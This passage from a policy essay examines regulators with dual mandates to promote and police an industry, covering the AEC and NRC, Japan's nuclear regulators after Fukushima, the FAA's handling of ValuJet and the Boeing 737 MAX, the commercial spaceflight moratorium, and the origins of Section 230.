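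The AEC's commissioners knew that their rules might not survive a lawsuit, because the agency's lawyers had told them so. In early 1970 the lawyers advised that a court would probably find that the act had widened the agency's responsibilities. Later that year they thought a court would probably consider the draft rules too weak. The commissioners then chose a stronger version from four options, though not the strongest.

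The AEC chose to protect the licensing schedule, which utilities watched closely, at the expense of environmental effects that were much harder to measure. Walker identifies fear of licensing delays as the "decisive factor" in that choice, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of multitask agencies predicts it. The AEC was also short of staff. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, and the average review of a construction permit lengthened from about 10 months in 1967 to about 18 months in 1970. But the shortage did not determine which work the AEC neglected.

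Environmental groups sued over the rules and over two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On July 23, 1971, a federal appeals court ruled against the AEC on every major point. The opinion, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1971), held that administrative difficulty, delay and cost did not justify setting aside the law's procedures. The judges wrote in *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971) that the agency could not "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for others to raise environmental objections.

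A new chairman, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal. The ruling affected 60 cases involving 83 reactor units, and licensing nearly stopped while the AEC rewrote its rules and retrained its staff. Walker thinks full compliance from the start would have caused less delay, which would mean the AEC's leniency harmed the industry it was meant to help.

Walker also notes that the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other public works, complied with the same law much more willingly than the AEC, though it was even more clearly a developer. This counts against blaming the dual mandate alone. The AEC's backlog and its sincere belief that nuclear power was good for the environment may have mattered as much. The AEC's resistance also wasn't forbearance in Holland's strict sense, because the AEC was narrowing a duty that Congress had placed on the agency itself, although license applicants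 benefited.

### Emergency cooling: dissent inside the agency

Between 1963 and 1969 the AEC issued 38 construction permits for reactors larger than 515 megawatts, 28 of them for units of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. If a broken pipe let the cooling water escape from a reactor this large, the fuel would stay hot enough to melt even after the reactor shut down. An AEC task force concluded in 1967 that the containment building might not hold in such an accident. Public safety therefore depended heavily on an emergency system that would quickly flood the core with water.

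In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model of a reactor core. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of the water flowed out through the break that had caused the leak. The model core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and differed from a real one in other ways. The result cast doubt on the calculations the AEC was using to approve emergency cooling systems, though it did not prove that the systems would fail.

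The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld them from its oversight committee in Congress. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem, it decided to issue interim standards. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, the AEC hurried because utilities short of power wanted faster licensing, the agency was seeking President Richard Nixon's support for breeder reactors, and bad news would have helped opponents of pending licenses. The AEC had also moved money from safety research on existing reactors to breeder development, over the objections of its regulatory staff.

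The interim standards did not settle the dispute, and in January 1972 the AEC opened national hearings, partly to keep the dispute from delaying individual plants. The hearings ran into 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of testimony. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, questioned the agency's witnesses and used its internal papers against it. Before the interim standards came out, two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned their superiors that the emergency systems were too poorly understood to give a clear basis for licensing. Engineers from the AEC-funded Oak Ridge National Laboratory also testified about their doubts. In December 1973 the AEC adopted stricter standards, which among other changes lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

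As with the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, the agency's own experts had raised the problem, so the AEC knew about it when it decided to press on. The AEC was probably right about the equipment despite their objections. When researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small working reactor in the late 1970s, it performed better than the official models had predicted. But the AEC had hidden the evidence that might have proved it wrong.

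The three cases show the AEC losing the trust of legislators, judges, scientists and the public. They contain little about whether companies came to expect the agency to overlook violations, which leaves a gap in the argument about enforcement credibility. Utilities complained throughout that the agency was too slow and demanding.

### What the split changed

The AEC had resisted a breakup since 1956. Harold Price, its chief regulator, and William Mitchell, its general counsel, argued that a separate safety agency would struggle to recruit good engineers and would lose daily contact with the AEC's laboratories. Their case was strongest while the government held most of the expertise, and even Anderson's staff found it persuasive. By 1974 private industry employed many nuclear engineers, and the oil crisis had made politicians want a larger agency for energy research. That year, the Energy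 Reorganization Act gave the AEC's safety work to the NRC and its research, development and weapons work to another new agency, whose duties later passed to the Department of Energy.

If the dual mandate had caused the leniency, enforcement should have become stricter after the split. The clearest comparison is between orders to stop production, the penalty a government has most reason to avoid in a strategic industry. In September 1974, as Congress was completing the split, the AEC told the owners of 21 reactors to shut them down and look for cracked pipes. In January 1975, within days of opening, the NRC gave a similar order for 23 reactors. The AEC was evidently willing to stop production before the split, though it may have acted more boldly because it was about to lose its promotional role.

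The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and licenses, along with some of its habits. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that a promotional outlook still influenced the NRC and that its preoccupation with licensing had come at the expense of safety. Yet two weeks before the accident, the NRC had shut down five reactors because of an error in calculating how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

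Regulators also remained concerned about the companies' finances. In 2001 NRC staff suspected that reactors like Davis-Besse in Ohio had cracks around the nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel. They wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of the year but agreed to let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the high-pressure coolant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power by then, so the cost of stopping a working plant, which any regulator must face, explains its leniency better than a dual mandate does.

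These cases suggest that separation helped less than its supporters hoped. It gave officials a clearer mission and removed their direct responsibility for the success of reactor programs. This fits Carrigan and Poole's conclusion that a regulator's structure affects its behavior but doesn't determine it. But the split came in the same decade as new environmental laws, more active courts, organized opponents and a serious accident, any of which could also have made regulation stricter.

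### Did the new regulator become too strict?

Many supporters of nuclear power blame the NRC for the opposite fault, regulating too strictly. In his May 2025 order on reforming the agency, President Trump supported this argument by noting that the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorized since had entered commercial operation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC suspended new operating licenses for months and required changes to plants that were already half built. Redoing finished work was expensive, and the delays added interest charges when rates were very high.

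The timing suggests that the newly independent regulator did not cause the industry's decline. Licensing reviews had already lengthened, and a court had brought licensing to a near standstill, while the AEC was still in charge. Utilities later canceled every reactor they ordered after 1973, and most of those orders came before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity had been doubling every ten years or less, but it grew much more slowly after the oil crisis, and utilities canceled coal plants too. The boom had also started from misleading prices. General Electric and Westinghouse sold their first large plants at fixed prices to win customers, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

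More recent experience supports the same conclusion. The two reactors in the president's count, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their license in 2012 and began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at a cost of more than $30 billion. Incomplete designs, faulty work and the main contractor's bankruptcy caused much of the overrun.

Strict regulation probably did raise costs and end some projects that were already in trouble. But part of the expense arose because the AEC had approved large reactors while important safety questions were still open. Its successor, the NRC, then had to require changes to plants that were already built or under construction, which cost more than changing the designs earlier would have. Archives cannot show how many more reactors utilities would have built under a milder NRC.

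### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan kept its safety regulator close to the industry's promoter for much longer. From 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was responsible for expanding nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry during their careers. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down.

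Japan's parliament set up an investigation into the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, with the power to demand documents. Its July 2012 report called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco). The regulators and Tepco had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the plant's ground level could knock out all its power, but the regulators neither ordered Tepco to act nor told the public. Investigators also found that utilities had lobbied against new safety rules because they feared lawsuits or the forced closure of existing reactors.

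This comes closer to a failure of enforcement than anything in the three AEC cases, because officials knew of a specific danger at an operating plant and left the company to deal with it. The Diet's investigators described it as capture. Capture is hard to separate from forbearance here, since a regulator that protected the utilities also served its own ministry's policy. Gordon and Hafer's test cannot be applied, because it requires politicians who change their minds, and Japanese governments supported nuclear power throughout.

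In September 2012 Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached it to the environment ministry and restricted transfers of its staff to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority issued tougher standards in 2013. No Japanese reactor ran from September 2013 until August 2015, at great cost to a country that imports most of its fuel. In November 2024 the authority formally rejected a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

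The old agency would probably not have gone so far. But the disaster had turned much of the public against nuclear power, and local governments and courts also kept some reactors closed, so Japan's experience does not show how much the new structure alone mattered. The pressure to promote nuclear power has partly returned. A 2023 law lets reactors run for more than 60 years by not counting time spent offline, and it moved the decision on operating lifetimes to the industry ministry. One of the authority's five commissioners, Akira Ishiwatari, voted against the change.

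The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which some AI executives and researchers have proposed as a model for an international AI agency, also has a dual mandate. It grew out of Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials for peaceful purposes. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure as far as it can that its assistance does not serve military ends. Promotion gives countries without nuclear weapons a reason to accept inspections, so removing it might weaken the agency's control. The IAEA's role also differs from the AEC's. Its inspectors mainly check whether governments are diverting nuclear material to weapons, its reactor safety standards are generally advisory, and it does not license power plants. It must refer serious violations of safeguards to the United Nations Security Council.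 An AI agency built on this model would verify what states do and have little power over the safety of companies' products.

### Has promotion returned to the American regulator?

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in June 2024 with large majorities from both parties, and it became law in July. It required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to provide for efficient regulation that does not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The new statement, which the NRC adopted in January 2025, commits it to protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. The law did not give the NRC the AEC's old role of building, financing and advertising reactors, and it left the legal safety standard unchanged. A regulator can become more efficient without becoming more lenient, since longer reviews do not always improve safety.

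Trump's May 2025 order went further. It presented nuclear energy as vital to national security and as a source of power for industries such as AI, and set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. It criticized the NRC for guarding against remote risks "instead of efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy," a task Congress had taken from the regulator in 1974. The order called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months, a reconsideration of the radiation limits and a rewrite of the NRC's regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. It also told the agency to cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose doubts the AEC set aside in the Fermi case, to the minimum the law allows.

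In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, without giving a public reason. Congress had set up the NRC as an independent body with fixed terms, but after Hanson's removal the other commissioners had reason to think their jobs might depend on the president's approval. A separate order he signed in May let the Department of Energy authorize test reactors outside the national laboratories without an NRC license, aiming to have three running by July 4, 2026. The department that promotes the technology also judges the safety of those reactors, which largely restores the arrangement Congress ended in 1974.

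The NRC is again under pressure to promote nuclear power, though more from the White House than from the law. Faster decisions alone don't prove that the agency has lowered its standards. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming well ahead of the original schedule. The commissioners granted a construction permit in March 2026, but the company still needs an operating license. Like Fermi, the reactor is cooled by liquid sodium. But the NRC could draw on decades of experience with such reactors, which the AEC lacked in 1956, and the site is far from any large city.

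The 18-month limit resembles the FDA's review deadlines, which clearly changed the timing of the agency's decisions and may have affected their quality. Reactors are few and take years to build, so operating records will not show for a long time whether faster licensing has made them less safe. An earlier sign would be how the NRC responds if a company has spent billions of dollars on a plant and the NRC's safety reviewers still have doubts when the company applies to operate it.

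## Aviation and spaceflight: what accident inquiries and staff surveys found

Congress ended the AEC's dual mandate by splitting the agency. For aviation it took a smaller step, removing most of the promotional language from the law and leaving the regulator intact. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which created the FAA, told it to regulate air commerce in a way that promoted both development and safety, and to promote and encourage civil aviation. Congress changed those words only after a crash in 1996, as the former FAA inspector Martha Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*

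### ValuJet 592 and the words Congress removed

ValuJet, a low-fare airline based in Atlanta, began flying in 1993 and expanded quickly. FlightGlobal (1996) reported that the FAA opened a 120-day special review of the airline in February 1996 because of its growth and four safety incidents in two months. That same month, FAA staff wrote in an internal memo that the agency should consider making ValuJet qualify for its operating certificate again. The FAA let the airline keep flying during the review. According to the aviation reporter Karen Walker, a leaked interim report listed violations that ranged from outdated manuals and poor records to more serious incidents, some from before the crash.

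On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire shortly after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Three days later the head of the FAA, David Hinson, told a Senate committee that if the agency called an airline safe, it was safe. "There is no grey area," he added. On June 17 the FAA grounded ValuJet for "serious deficiencies" in maintenance, using a consent order, a binding settlement in which a firm accepts a regulator's terms without a trial. According to Government Executive's *ValuJet Crash Claims More Victims* (1996), the grounding embarrassed Hinson and the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, who had also vouched for the airline. The FAA cleared ValuJet to fly again at the end of August.

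The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, traced the fire on the ValuJet plane to oxygen generators that the airline was illegally carrying as cargo (*In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain*, August 1997). Ramon Lopez, summarizing the findings for the trade press, listed failures by the maintenance contractor that had handled the generators, by ValuJet, which had not supervised the contractor, and by the FAA. In 1988 the NTSB had recommended smoke detectors and fire suppression in this type of cargo hold, but the FAA had decided that the cost was not justified. In its safety recommendations, the NTSB (1997) concluded that a smoke alarm would have given the crew more time to land and, if the fire began before takeoff, would probably have kept the plane on the ground.

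The FAA's failures before the ValuJet crash were only partly forbearance. The agency knew that ValuJet was breaking rules and was slow to stop it. But its refusal to write a rule on cargo holds contributed more directly to the deaths, and that was not forbearance because there was no rule to enforce.

In October 1996 Congress amended the law. Section 401 of U.S. Congress' *104th Congress Public Law 264* has the heading "Elimination of dual mandate," but it eliminated less than that suggests:

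| Subject | Before October 1996 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Order of priorities | No explicit ranking | "safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| Aim in regulating air commerce | To promote "its development and safety" | To promote safety |
| Civil aeronautics | "promoting, encouraging, and developing" | "encouraging and developing," with "new aviation technology" added |
| General duty of the FAA's head | To encourage the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce | To encourage the development of civil aeronautics and the safety of air commerce |

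Congress thus removed the word "promoting" from the FAA's duties but still required it to encourage the industry. The congressional negotiators who settled the final text explained that they did not intend "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions" but wanted to address public perceptions of a conflict. The older wording also remained in the U.S. Code (2011), which listed "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" among the economic policies for the transportation secretary.

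Congress changed the FAA's statutory wording but not its staff, structure or political oversight, so any later change in the agency's behavior might have shown the effect of the wording alone. The agency was still lenient at times. In 2003 it adopted a program that treated the companies it regulated as customers. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 aircraft without required checks for fuselage cracks, and a supervising inspector let the airline keep flying some of them for about another week. The supervisor was a friend of Southwest's compliance manager, who had once been an FAA inspector, so this case looks more like regulatory capture than government policy. After two other inspectors took the matter to Congress, the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million and settled for $7.5 million.

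### How delegation works

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft. For more than 50 years it has delegated some checks to employees of the companies it regulates. Regulators in other countries do the same.

A manufacturer proposes how it will prove that a new design meets each safety rule. The FAA then decides which proofs it will judge itself and which it will leave to the company. For the delegated items, the company's engineers run tests and write analyses, and other employees, called authorized representatives, decide on the FAA's behalf whether the results satisfy the rule. The FAA checks some of their work, giving priority to the riskier items, and issues a type certificate for the design. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA can authorize the company to issue.

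The FAA created the current system in 2005 and put it fully into effect in 2009. It gave approved companies a larger role in choosing and managing their representatives. The companies therefore control the pay and careers of people who are supposed to make some decisions as the FAA would.

The case for delegation is that the company's engineers know the product best. In theory, the FAA delegates familiar, low-risk items and keeps new or critical ones. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* (2022) notes that manufacturers of large aircraft have routinely handled more than 90 percent of the work for several decades. A high share of delegated work therefore does not by itself prove danger.

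### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus model. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from that sensor made the software push the nose down repeatedly on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

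The most detailed official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing. Between 42 and 45 FAA staff in Seattle oversaw about 1,500 Boeing representatives.

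In 2016 Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful. Some FAA officials did not learn of this change or did not understand its importance. In January 2017 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked an FAA official to delete MCAS from a document on pilot training because it operated "way outside the normal operating envelope." His email is in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Records*. The FAA first analyzed the software in detail in January 2019, after the first crash.

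Much of this resulted from a lack of information rather than a decision to be lenient. An unfinished FAA review in early 2019 concluded that Boeing had complied with the rules on MCAS. Delegation had left the agency knowing too little about the design to see that it needed to intervene.

A dispute over the MAX's rudder cable is closer to forbearance. In 2014 an FAA manager wrote that Boeing had not protected the cable from fragments of a broken engine as well as a rule required. Boeing objected that changing the design was impractical and might affect its schedule. At least six FAA specialists refused to approve a paper that would let Boeing comply without changing the design. In January 2017 a review panel agreed with them that the FAA lacked the information to find the aircraft compliant. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later, and in June managers upheld the paper.

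In February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office rejected a change to lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. Boeing appealed, and managers accepted the change a week later. The committee's leaders acknowledged in a letter to the FAA that both decisions might have reasonable explanations. Still, in both cases someone more senior had overruled staff who believed they had found a breach.

The pressure also came from Congress, which passed a law in October 2018, three weeks before the first MAX crash, with the goal of making full use of delegation. The FAA's unions had warned the agency in February 2017 that trusting a company under financial pressure to always judge its own compliance correctly "contradicts human nature."

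A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was less critical, concluding in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was a necessary part of it. The House investigators blamed regulatory capture, but the agency's understaffing and lawmakers' instructions to delegate more could also explain their evidence.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the MAX later than China, the European Union and many others did, but kept it grounded for 20 months, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Boeing was one of the country's largest exporters and military suppliers, but the government still took severe action once the danger was obvious.

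### What the surveys asked

Accident inquiries concentrate on the decisions that preceded a disaster, but surveys can show whether pressure was more widespread. The research organization MITRE surveyed the FAA's safety division for the agency between October 2019 and February 2020 (FlightGlobal, 2020). About 25 percent of the division's 7,100 people responded. MITRE also interviewed 17 executives and labor leaders and held focus groups.

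Forty-nine percent of respondents disagreed that the FAA makes "data-driven decisions about safety regardless of ..." In the branch that certifies aircraft, 54 percent thought the agency did not delegate appropriately, compared with 43 percent across the division. Fifty-six percent of the branch thought outside influence was affecting safety. But 69 percent of respondents in the division were comfortable reporting safety concerns. Participants said that companies facing an obstacle would bypass FAA staff and go to senior managers or Congress.

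Boeing had surveyed its own representatives, who saw the same process from inside the company:

| Survey | Responses | Reported pressure or interference | Feared consequences of reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, November 2016 | More than 520 people | 39% | 29% |
| Boeing, 2019 | 60% of about 1,000 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| Integrity Lab for Boeing, May 2022 | 71% of about 1,000 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

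In the 2016 survey, four-fifths of the respondents who had perceived "potential undue pressure" had done so more than once. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, stressed to Congress that 97 percent of respondents understood how to report such pressure. According to Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*, the survey covered people working on a range of airliners, so it does not measure conditions on the MAX alone.

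Reported interference had fallen by 2022, which is encouraging, but Aviation Week cautions against comparing the surveys directly because Boeing ran the earlier ones and an outside firm ran the last one. The FAA had also helped write the new questions.

The low response rate to the FAA survey is a more serious problem. Unhappy staff may have been more likely to answer, especially with the MAX in the news. If everyone who did not respond had trusted the agency's decisions, about 12 percent of the division would have disagreed, not 49 percent. That would still be more than 800 people, but it would suggest that distrust was much less widespread. Frightened employees may also have stayed silent, which would make the survey understate disagreement.

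Surveys also cannot show whether pressure changed a decision, because a representative may feel pressured to approve a test and still refuse. No comparable survey exists from before 1996, so these results cannot show what Congress achieved by amending the mandate.

### After the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law gave the FAA more control over who serves as a company's representative, required it to assign advisers to these representatives, and provided for penalties when managers interfere with their work. It also restricted the delegation of new or unusual safety-critical features until the FAA had reviewed them. Congress also required an annual survey of the FAA's safety staff, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation*. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture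 Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the questionnaire the FAA developed for this purpose.

Congress soon relaxed the law's requirement that any airliner certified after December 27, 2022, have a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX by then, and Congress exempted them that same week. In return, Boeing had to add other safety features and eventually install them on existing MAX aircraft. These conditions make the exemption easier to defend than a simple extension would have been.

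The FAA became somewhat stricter about delegation. In 2022 it renewed Boeing's authority for three years instead of the usual five and asked for better protection against interference. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of undue pressure on representatives at its South Carolina factory. The FAA also collected $5.4 million that year because Boeing had missed targets in a 2015 settlement, which allowed up to $24 million in further penalties.

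On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had left out the four bolts that secure the panel. In June 2025 it blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and cited the FAA for ineffective inspections that had not made Boeing correct repeated problems with its records of removed parts.

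The FAA grounded similar aircraft within a day and later that month barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month. Time inconsistency should make a government reluctant to restrict a strategic company's sales like this. AirlineGeeks' *Boeing Tries Culture Shift After Worker Survey Shows Morale Issues* (2025) reported that the limit was still in force in April 2025. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after inspecting the production lines. Keeping the limit unchanged for 21 months and then raising it slightly looks more like holding Boeing to a condition than retreating quickly.

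The agency also began to restore delegation. It had taken back the final airworthiness checks on the MAX in 2019 and on the 787 in 2022. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks. Two weeks earlier, the FAA had proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations that included pressuring a representative to approve a MAX that did not meet the rules, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The rotation resembles the one between state and federal bank examiners, which seems to have weakened supervision. However, the FAA could use it to compare Boeing's checks with its own.

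### Boeing's criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA by misleading the officials who decided how much training MAX pilots needed. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, but most of this was compensation for airlines, and $243.6 million was a criminal fine. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner, the only individual prosecutors charged.

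The Alaska Airlines accident happened two days before the agreement's three-year term ended. In May 2024 prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine equal to the first and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, objecting to how the government would choose the monitor and to the court's limited role.

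In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors agreed not to prosecute Boeing rather than negotiate another plea or go to trial. Boeing accepted terms worth about $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for its own compliance and safety programs. It would hire a consultant instead of having a monitor. Judge O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, writing that he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest but lacked the authority to prevent it. Some of the families asked an appeals court to intervene.

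The Justice Department defended the agreement as a certain result that avoided the risk of losing at trial, and some families supported it. A conviction could have threatened Boeing's eligibility for government contracts, although that does not prove that prosecutors relented for this reason. Prosecutors gave up the conviction after Boeing had already agreed to plead guilty, which fits the definition of forbearance better than anything in the certification of the MAX. The two criminal fines total about $487 million, a small fraction of what the grounding cost Boeing, so the threat of another grounding is probably the stronger deterrent.

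### Why flying became safer anyway

US airlines became much safer while the FAA had a duty to promote aviation, and safer still after the agency lost part of that duty. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation cites an FAA figure that deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 percent in the 20 years before 2018. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights. This record would be hard to explain if promotion or delegation had seriously damaged safety.

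Flying also became safer outside the United States. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Safety improved in countries with very different regulators, so better engines, navigation and training probably mattered more than the wording of the FAA's mandate.

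Airlines also have strong reasons of their own to prevent crashes. An accident is public and immediate, frightens customers away, and exposes the company to lawsuits. An airline may therefore comply with safety rules even if it expects no fine. These reasons are weaker for manufacturers, because most passengers do not choose a flight by aircraft model, airlines have few other suppliers, and a design flaw may stay hidden for years.

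Independent investigation helps the industry learn from crashes. The NTSB neither promotes airlines nor writes the rules, so it can blame the FAA, as it did over ValuJet and the Alaska Airlines panel. But it cannot force the FAA to act. It made a recommendation on cargo holds in 1988, and the FAA did not require smoke detection and fire suppression in them until 1998.

Some leniency may have improved safety. The same 1996 law that amended the FAA's mandate let the agency keep voluntarily submitted safety information secret if disclosure would discourage people from providing it. In later programs, the FAA did not punish airline staff who reported their own honest mistakes, and so learned of hazards it might otherwise have missed. This differs from overruling specialists who have already found a hazard. In 2015 the FAA extended its preference for correction over punishment to unintentional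 violations generally. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that the FAA had not evaluated whether the policy worked.

The US record counts only deaths on US airlines, so it leaves out the 346 people who died abroad on the Boeing 737 MAX, an American aircraft that the FAA had certified. A long run without crashes can make officials less careful, and the House investigators thought this had happened before the MAX disasters. The run ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The FAA's data had already recorded thousands of close encounters there. That failure involved air traffic control, which the FAA both operates and oversees, not favoritism toward a company.

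Accident inquiries have the opposite bias and make leniency look more dangerous than it usually is. Investigators start with a crash and look for earlier warnings. The FAA's files must contain similar memos about airlines that never crashed, as well as disputes in which managers overruled specialists without harm. The dispute over the rudder cable is one example, since neither MAX crash involved the cable. Without a count of those cases, nobody can calculate how much an ignored warning raises the risk of an accident.

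### The spaceflight moratorium

The FAA still has an explicit duty to promote commercial spaceflight. Federal law requires the transportation secretary, who acts through an FAA office, to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches. The same office licenses those launches and protects people on the ground.

It may not write general rules to protect the people on board. Congress imposed this ban in 2004 so that companies could gain experience with different designs first. Passengers must receive written warnings of the risks and consent to them. The FAA can still restrict a design or practice that has caused a serious injury or come close to doing so. Congress set the ban to expire after eight years but has extended it repeatedly, much as it did a temporary ban on taxing internet access:

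| Law | New end date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original law, December 2004 | December 2012 | Let companies gain flight experience |
| FAA law, February 2012 | October 2015 | Commercial passenger flights had not begun |
| Stopgap law, September 2015 | Spring 2016 | Congress was still negotiating a longer extension |
| Space law, November 2015 | October 2023 | Still little experience, and companies wanted time to develop voluntary standards |
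| Stopgap laws from September 2023 | Successive dates in 2024 | Congress had not finished a wider aviation law |
| FAA law, May 2024 | January 2028 | Companies argued that flights were too few and designs too varied |

The early extensions had a sound basis, because regular passenger flights began only in 2021. The case was weaker by 2023, when the research organization RAND recommended letting the ban expire. Extensions have lengthened the pause from eight years to 23. Skeptics of the option-value argument would expect this, although the passengers, like patients who try unproven drugs, accept the risk for their own benefit.

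A fatal accident in October 2014 showed the effects of the dual mandate more directly. SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that Scaled Composites was testing for Virgin Galactic, broke apart over California after the co-pilot unlocked part of its tail too early. He died, and the pilot was badly injured. The NTSB found that the company had not protected the craft against this single human error. The FAA at first missed that the company's hazard analysis did not meet the agency's rules on human error, then waived the requirement without a request from the company. The investigators also found that pressure to approve permits within 120 days and poor contact between the FAA's and the company's technical staff had weakened the FAA's review. The waiver was ordinary forbearance, and the deadline favored the part of the office's work that was easiest to measure.

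The office has inconsistently enforced the rules that protect the public. In December 2020 SpaceX launched a prototype of its Starship rocket after the FAA had refused to waive a limit on the danger from an explosion. The agency made the company investigate and delayed its next test, but imposed no fine. In September 2024 the agency proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 for breaching its license terms in two launches in 2023. Fines of that size are trivial for a company that charges tens of millions of dollars per launch, so the FAA's real power over SpaceX is its ability to delay or refuse a license.

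## Internet safe harbors: how early leniency became permanent law

In the 1990s Congress shielded internet companies from many lawsuits over what their customers posted. This safe harbor was early leniency toward an industry that politicians wanted to grow, though it was not forbearance in Holland's sense. Its history of more than 30 years is an unusually long record of how hard such leniency is to take back.

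### A broad shield and a conditional one

Before 1996, an online service that moderated its users' posts risked being held liable for them. A court dismissed a libel suit against CompuServe in 1991 because the company had no way of knowing what was in a newsletter it carried. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher, largely because it moderated its message boards. Congress removed this risk in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Act. The Congressional Research Service describes Section 230 as a federal immunity for publishing another person's content online. The main exceptions are federal crimes, intellectual property and communications privacy.

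The text of Section 230 left open whether a company stayed protected after someone told it about a harmful post. Kenneth Zeran raised that question when he sued America Online (AOL). In April 1995 an anonymous AOL user had advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and given Zeran's phone number. Zeran received many abusive calls, including death threats, and complained to AOL, but similar posts kept appearing. In November 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred his lawsuit even though AOL knew about the posts. The judges reasoned that if every complaint could make a service liable, it would delete whatever anyone complained about.

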